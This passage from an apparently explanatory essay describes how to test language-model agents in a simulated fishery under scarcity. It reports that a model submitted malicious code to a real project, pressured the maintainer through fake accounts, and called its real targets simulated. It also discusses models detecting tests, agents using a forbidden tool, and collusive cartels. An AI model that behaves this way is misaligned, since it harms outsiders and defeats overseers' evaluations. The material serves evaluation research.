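| Groups with any spiteful act | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Groups that took the village's fish | 1 | 2 | 8 | 24 |
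| Groups with self-serving false reports | 3 | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| Median rounds until the catch was sustainable | 1 | 1 | 2 | 11 |

In the shortage, 60 per cent of the groups used to plenty sustained the stock, compared with 80 per cent of those used to scarcity. The estimated effect of learning in plenty is therefore −20 percentage points (95 per cent interval about −34 to −6). Comparing lasting scarcity with lasting plenty would have shown a fall of only 17.5 points, which is the 37.5-point fall from plenty–plenty to plenty–scarcity minus the 20 points due to learning in plenty.

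The groups used to plenty also took the village's fish three times as often. Suppose that, among the groups that sustained their own stock, 14 of the 48 used to plenty did this, compared with 3 of the 64 used to scarcity. Then only 34 groups used to plenty sustained their own stock without taking the village's fish, as the claim requires, compared with 61 used to scarcity. The cooperative would have missed much of this difference if it had measured only its own stock.

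### When the learning happens in training

The four arms test what agents learn during a single interaction. To study the effects of training instead, researchers can train some copies of one model in plenty, some in scarcity and some in a mixture of the two. They can then freeze the copies and test each one in both plenty and scarcity, with no record of earlier rounds. Here, x in B(x, y) stands for the training conditions. Peysakhovich and Rand used a similar design to study cooperative habits in people.

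The models should differ only in the resource level they were trained with. A fishery that collapses early gives agents fewer decisions to learn from, so researchers should match the number of decisions as well as the number of games. Agents also receive larger rewards in plenty, which can produce larger changes in a model, so it helps to put rewards on a common scale. A separate test of general ability can show whether one kind of training made the model less competent.

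If mixed training includes a growth rate of 0.25, the model may simply memorise 1.56 tonnes as the right catch. Researchers can test for this by changing the fishery's capacity to 90 tonnes, a value that never appeared in training. The sustainable catch is then about 1.41 tonnes, and a model that has memorised 1.56 will slowly empty the fishery.

The unit of analysis is now the trained model rather than the group. Eighty groups from one trained model can show precisely how that model behaves, but another training run in the same conditions might turn out differently. Zheng and colleagues point out that an exact two-sided test comparing three runs with three others can never give a p-value below 0.10. With four trained models per condition, the lowest possible value is 2/70, or about 0.03. Comparing plenty, scarcity and mixed training would therefore require at least 12 trained models, and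 more unless the difference is very consistent.

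## What a test result does and does not show

In the fishing cooperative's invented result, 60 per cent of the groups that had first fished in plenty sustained the stock through the shortage, compared with 80 per cent of those that had not. The result doesn't show why fishing in plenty made groups less likely to sustain the stock. The agents might have misjudged the new limit, been guided by their earnings, copied one another or turned hostile. The cooperative can separate these explanations by changing one feature of the shortage at a time and testing fresh groups.

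### Finding the cause of a fall

To test for inability, the cooperative has to tell agents in groups from both backgrounds that each boat can take 1.56 tonnes a round without running down the stock. Suppose this raises the number of successful groups from 48 to 63 out of 80 among those used to plenty, and from 64 to 65 out of 80 among those used to scarcity. The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 2.5, so most of the effect of plenty came from agents not working out the new limit. If the numbers rise to 60 and 76 instead, many groups of both kinds lacked the information, but the 20-point gap remains and needs another explanation.

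A model's general ability is a poor guide to whether it needs this help. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five leading agents to predict, at each step of a task, how much more of their budget they would need. The correlation between an agent's strength and its awareness of its budget was about 0.35, so one accounts for only about an eighth of the variation in the other. This estimate is rough because it comes from only five agents.

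To test how boats respond to incentives, the cooperative can charge them for catching more than the limit of 1.56 tonnes. Suppose a tonne of fish earns 1 unit of money and the charge is 1.5 units for each tonne above the limit. A boat that takes 2 tonnes then earns 2 − 0.44 × 1.5 = 1.34 units, less than the 1.56 it would earn by stopping at the limit. Because boats also learn the limit from the charge, these groups should be compared with groups that know the limit but pay no charge.

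Scripted partners show how an agent reacts to others. The cooperative places one agent with three simple programs that each take 1.56 tonnes, and another agent with three that each take 2. It should measure each agent's own catch, because the programs' catches largely determine what happens to the stock. For example, an agent that takes 2 tonnes while its partners each take 1.56 would need roughly 70 rounds to empty the fishery.

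In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) changed the record of past rounds instead of the partners. Copies of seven open models, all weaker than today's best, played four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell when the copies could see more past rounds. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92 per cent of prisoner's dilemma rounds when it saw the last two rounds, but in 21 per cent when it saw the last 80. In another game, the researchers kept the record at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested this way, so the length of the record was not the main problem.

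The invented rounds do not quite isolate the agent's reaction to others, because they changed the agent's own past moves as well as its partner's, and a language model may simply continue its own pattern. A test in the fishing cooperative could change only the partners' past catches and adjust the past stock levels to match.

The same experiments show that extra reasoning can be a misleading test of inability. In the game that gave it the most trouble, Llama-3.3-70B with an 80-round record cooperated every time when it answered directly, but only 7 per cent of the time when it reasoned first. Lack of thought therefore doesn't explain its failures to cooperate after reasoning.

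In the cooperative's test for spite, an agent can pay to destroy another boat's income. It might do so merely because the instructions mention the option, so the cooperative adds a second option that costs the same and does nothing.

| What the cooperative finds | What it can conclude |
|---|---|
| Groups used to plenty catch up with the others once all know the quota | They had not worked out the new limit |
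| The quota helps both kinds of group equally | Inability makes the shortage harder for everyone, but does not explain the effect of plenty |
| Agents know the quota but keep to it only when exceeding it costs them money | They respond to incentives, and concern for the stock was too weak to restrain them |
| Agents overfish among overfishing partners and hold back among restrained ones | They follow what others do |
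| Agents take 2 tonnes whatever the quota, the charge or the partners | They have a fixed habit or are pursuing some other goal; these tests cannot tell which |
| Agents pay to destroy income but ignore the option that does nothing | They are acting out of spite |

Several of these can be true at once. For example, an agent might follow its partners only because it cannot work out the limit for itself. If so, telling it the quota should also make it less responsive to them.

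### Shortages in text and real budgets

A language-model agent in the fishery reads that the stock has fallen and writes down a number, but it never goes without fish itself. In the pressure tests by Sehwag and colleagues, where the shortages also existed only in messages, more than 90 per cent of GPT-4o's uses of the forbidden tool came immediately after a message. This suggests that GPT-4o was reacting to words, but it also had fewer chances to act at any other moment, because it gave up on the task at about half of the pressure levels and each time it did so another message arrived.

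Adding detail to a story does not make its stakes real. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) compares abstract gambles with realistic decisions, such as whether to plant a traditional crop or an experimental drought-resistant one. The paper takes no position on whether the models treat any of these choices as having real consequences.

Agents face real limits on computing, and they often manage them badly. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), each agent had 5 million tokens to build a cheap tool that could do a job in its place. A program stopped any agent that used them up, which happened in 21 of 60 runs. When the researchers repeated those runs without the cut-off, some agents produced much better results. A limit that exists only in the instructions is weaker. *Agent Contracts* (2026) cites research in which models often exceeded a stated token budget when it was tight.

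These agents were spending their own allowance, so the results show skill, not how agents treat one another. They do suggest that an agent could use up a shared quota without any selfish motive. Hansen and colleagues came closer to testing both together by deducting energy for the tokens agents actually wrote, but that energy was still simulated.

In a more direct test, four agents would share a real pool of tokens, each doing a separate job for a different user. If one agent took too much, another user's job would stop unfinished. Researchers could run this test with a dozen models and compare the results with those from the fishery. Fishery scores would help predict how a model shares a computing quota only if the models that overfish also tend to drain the pool. Without such a comparison, the fishery results support claims only about simulated shortages.

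### When models recognise a test

Models may also behave differently because they suspect that someone is testing them. Evaluation awareness is the ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers usually measure it by showing a model transcripts of both and calculating how often it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

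Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (*EvalDetectBench*, 2026) report that the best of nine models in a 2025 study scored 0.83 at telling tests from real interactions, and 0.95 on records of agents at work. They then tried 12 models on 413 tests and 333 real interactions. The scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. All three companies have since released stronger models.

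These figures measure what a model can recognise when asked, not whether it thinks about the matter unprompted or acts on it. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion of being tested in 20 per cent of cases early in training and 80 per cent later. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models examined internally distinguish tests from ordinary use, whatever they write. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one leading model because the model voiced its suspicions so often.

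If agents suspect they are being tested, they may behave better because they think someone is watching, or worse because they think nobody can get hurt. Comparing two arms removes this distortion only if agents are equally suspicious in both, and a sudden cut in the fish supply may itself look like a test.

Suppose 80 per cent of groups in each arm sustain the stock, and groups that suspect a test always sustain it. If 20 per cent of the groups used to scarcity are suspicious, the success rate x among the rest is 75 per cent, since 0.2 + 0.8x = 0.8. If half of the groups used to plenty are suspicious, the rate among the rest is 60 per cent. The two arms would then have equal results despite a 15-point difference in how often groups sustain the stock when they believe the fishery is real.

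### What happened when the target was real

The obvious remedy is to convince the agent that its actions have real consequences. An incident in July 2026 let researchers see how much difference this makes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5, with open internet access and some safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* calls these "deliberately permissive conditions". The model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. It described its targets as simulated. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

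In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with a simulator in place of the internet. They cut the record off just before the model submitted its code, then condensed what remained into the kind of summary long-running agents work from. They added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. They ran 25 trials with each number of statements.

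Mythos 5 continued the attack in every trial, even when the summary contained all 16 statements. Yet when researchers asked it separately, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task once the summary contained about four of them. Only a section telling it not to attack greatly reduced the attacks, and even then it attacked in 3 of 25 trials. An explicit order therefore restrained the model far more than knowing that it would hurt someone.

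In the fishery, therefore, asking agents whether overfishing would harm the village cannot replace watching what they catch. An evaluator also should not dismiss bad conduct because the agent called its surroundings simulated. Mythos 5 made the same claim when its target was real, and its arguments were poor. Its most common argument was that the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers have such files too.

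Newer models did better, but it is hard to know why. In a wider set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, and the later Claude Opus 5.5 in none. Mythos 5 said it might be in an alignment test (a test of whether it would behave as intended) in only 2 per cent of runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the newer models behaved better or were better at detecting tests. The result for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret for a different reason, because it attempted delivery in 32 per cent of runs but stated in 89 per cent that the responses from its tools were fabricated.

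The replays were also simulations, and no resource ran short in them. They are evidence of how models treat outsiders during a difficult task, and a shortage could make many tasks difficult in the same way.

### How far human findings carry over

Much of the evidence on scarcity comes from people, but some of it should apply to software. The argument that a shorter future weakens cooperation applies to any agent that weighs later rewards against present ones. Pooling fails when all members run short at once, whether a drought hits two farms or a power cut stops two programs that lend each other computing time. Institutions also work on software, as Tewolde and colleagues showed when they tested contracts.

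Other mechanisms depend on bodies and ancestry. Hungry people cheat more to get food, and stress can change how people make decisions. A language model has no blood sugar or stress hormones, so if the word "starving" changes its behaviour, it may be reproducing what people write about starvation. Kinship does not carry over simply either, because copies of one model are more alike than any siblings but have no evolutionary history of helping relatives.

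The analogy rests on more than shared mathematics, because models learn from human writing and sometimes behave as people do. Liu and colleagues note that an earlier experiment with human players also found that too long a memory reduced cooperation. If models pick up human habits from that writing, studies of droughts and famines could suggest where the models will fail.

However, similar behaviour can have different causes. *Representation Without Control* (2026) examines whether models, like people, tend to take different risks after a final loss than after one that exists only on paper. It warns that a model could reproduce this pattern just by reacting to the wording. It also cites evidence that models are sensitive to phrasing in ways that people are not, and that their answers vary less than those of human samples.

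The lack of variety matters a great deal in a commons. If each of four people has a 20 per cent chance of overfishing and they decide independently, all four will overfish in about one group in 625. With four copies that have the same 20 per cent chance but always decide alike, this will happen in one group in five. A group of copies may also have no careful members for the others to follow, as a village might.

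Evaluators can test the analogy by keeping the numbers the same and calling the resource "food" in some groups and "credits" in others. An agent that responds only to incentives should act the same way in both. If an agent becomes aggressive only when the scarce resource is called "food", it is responding to the story, and the result may not apply to an agent short of computing time. Human studies are therefore more useful for choosing which conditions to vary than for predicting how often a model will misbehave.

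### When cooperation does harm

Agents can harm outsiders by cooperating, even without taking the outsiders' fish. Suppose the four boats sell to a village where the price of a tonne is 10 minus the total number of tonnes on sale. In the shortage, the fishery can supply 6.25 tonnes a round, which sell for 3.75 a tonne and earn the agents about 23.4. If the agents agree to land only 5 tonnes, the price rises to 5 and they earn 25. The stock thrives and the agents keep their agreement, but the villagers get less fish and pay a third more per tonne.

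Judged by its restraint, this cartel would appear to be conserving the stock very well. The cooperative can expose the cartel by restoring the growth rate to 0.4, at which the fishery can again support a catch of 8 tonnes. Agents that were protecting the stock then have a reason to land more, while a cartel does best to keep landing 5 tonnes.

An agent can also score well on sharing by giving away what belongs to the member it works for. If it lands 1.56 tonnes and gives half a tonne to a neighbour, it keeps only 1.06 tonnes, which is less than the 1.25 its boat needs, and the member goes bankrupt. One of the small models in Hansen's experiment gave away its energy in much the same way.

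Training for cooperation could make this worse. Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on examples of forward-looking reasoning, 98 per cent of which ended in cooperation. Given an 80-round record, the trained model almost always cooperated in three of the four games. This helps when its partners do the same, but in the prisoner's dilemma from the earlier sections, an agent that always cooperates with a partner that keeps cheating gets 0 instead of 1 in every round, and its owner bears the loss.

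Before the test, the cooperative should decide how much each agent may give away, to whom, and when it should stop helping a partner that never helps in return. An agent that stays within those limits may lower the group's sharing score even though it is doing what its owner asked.
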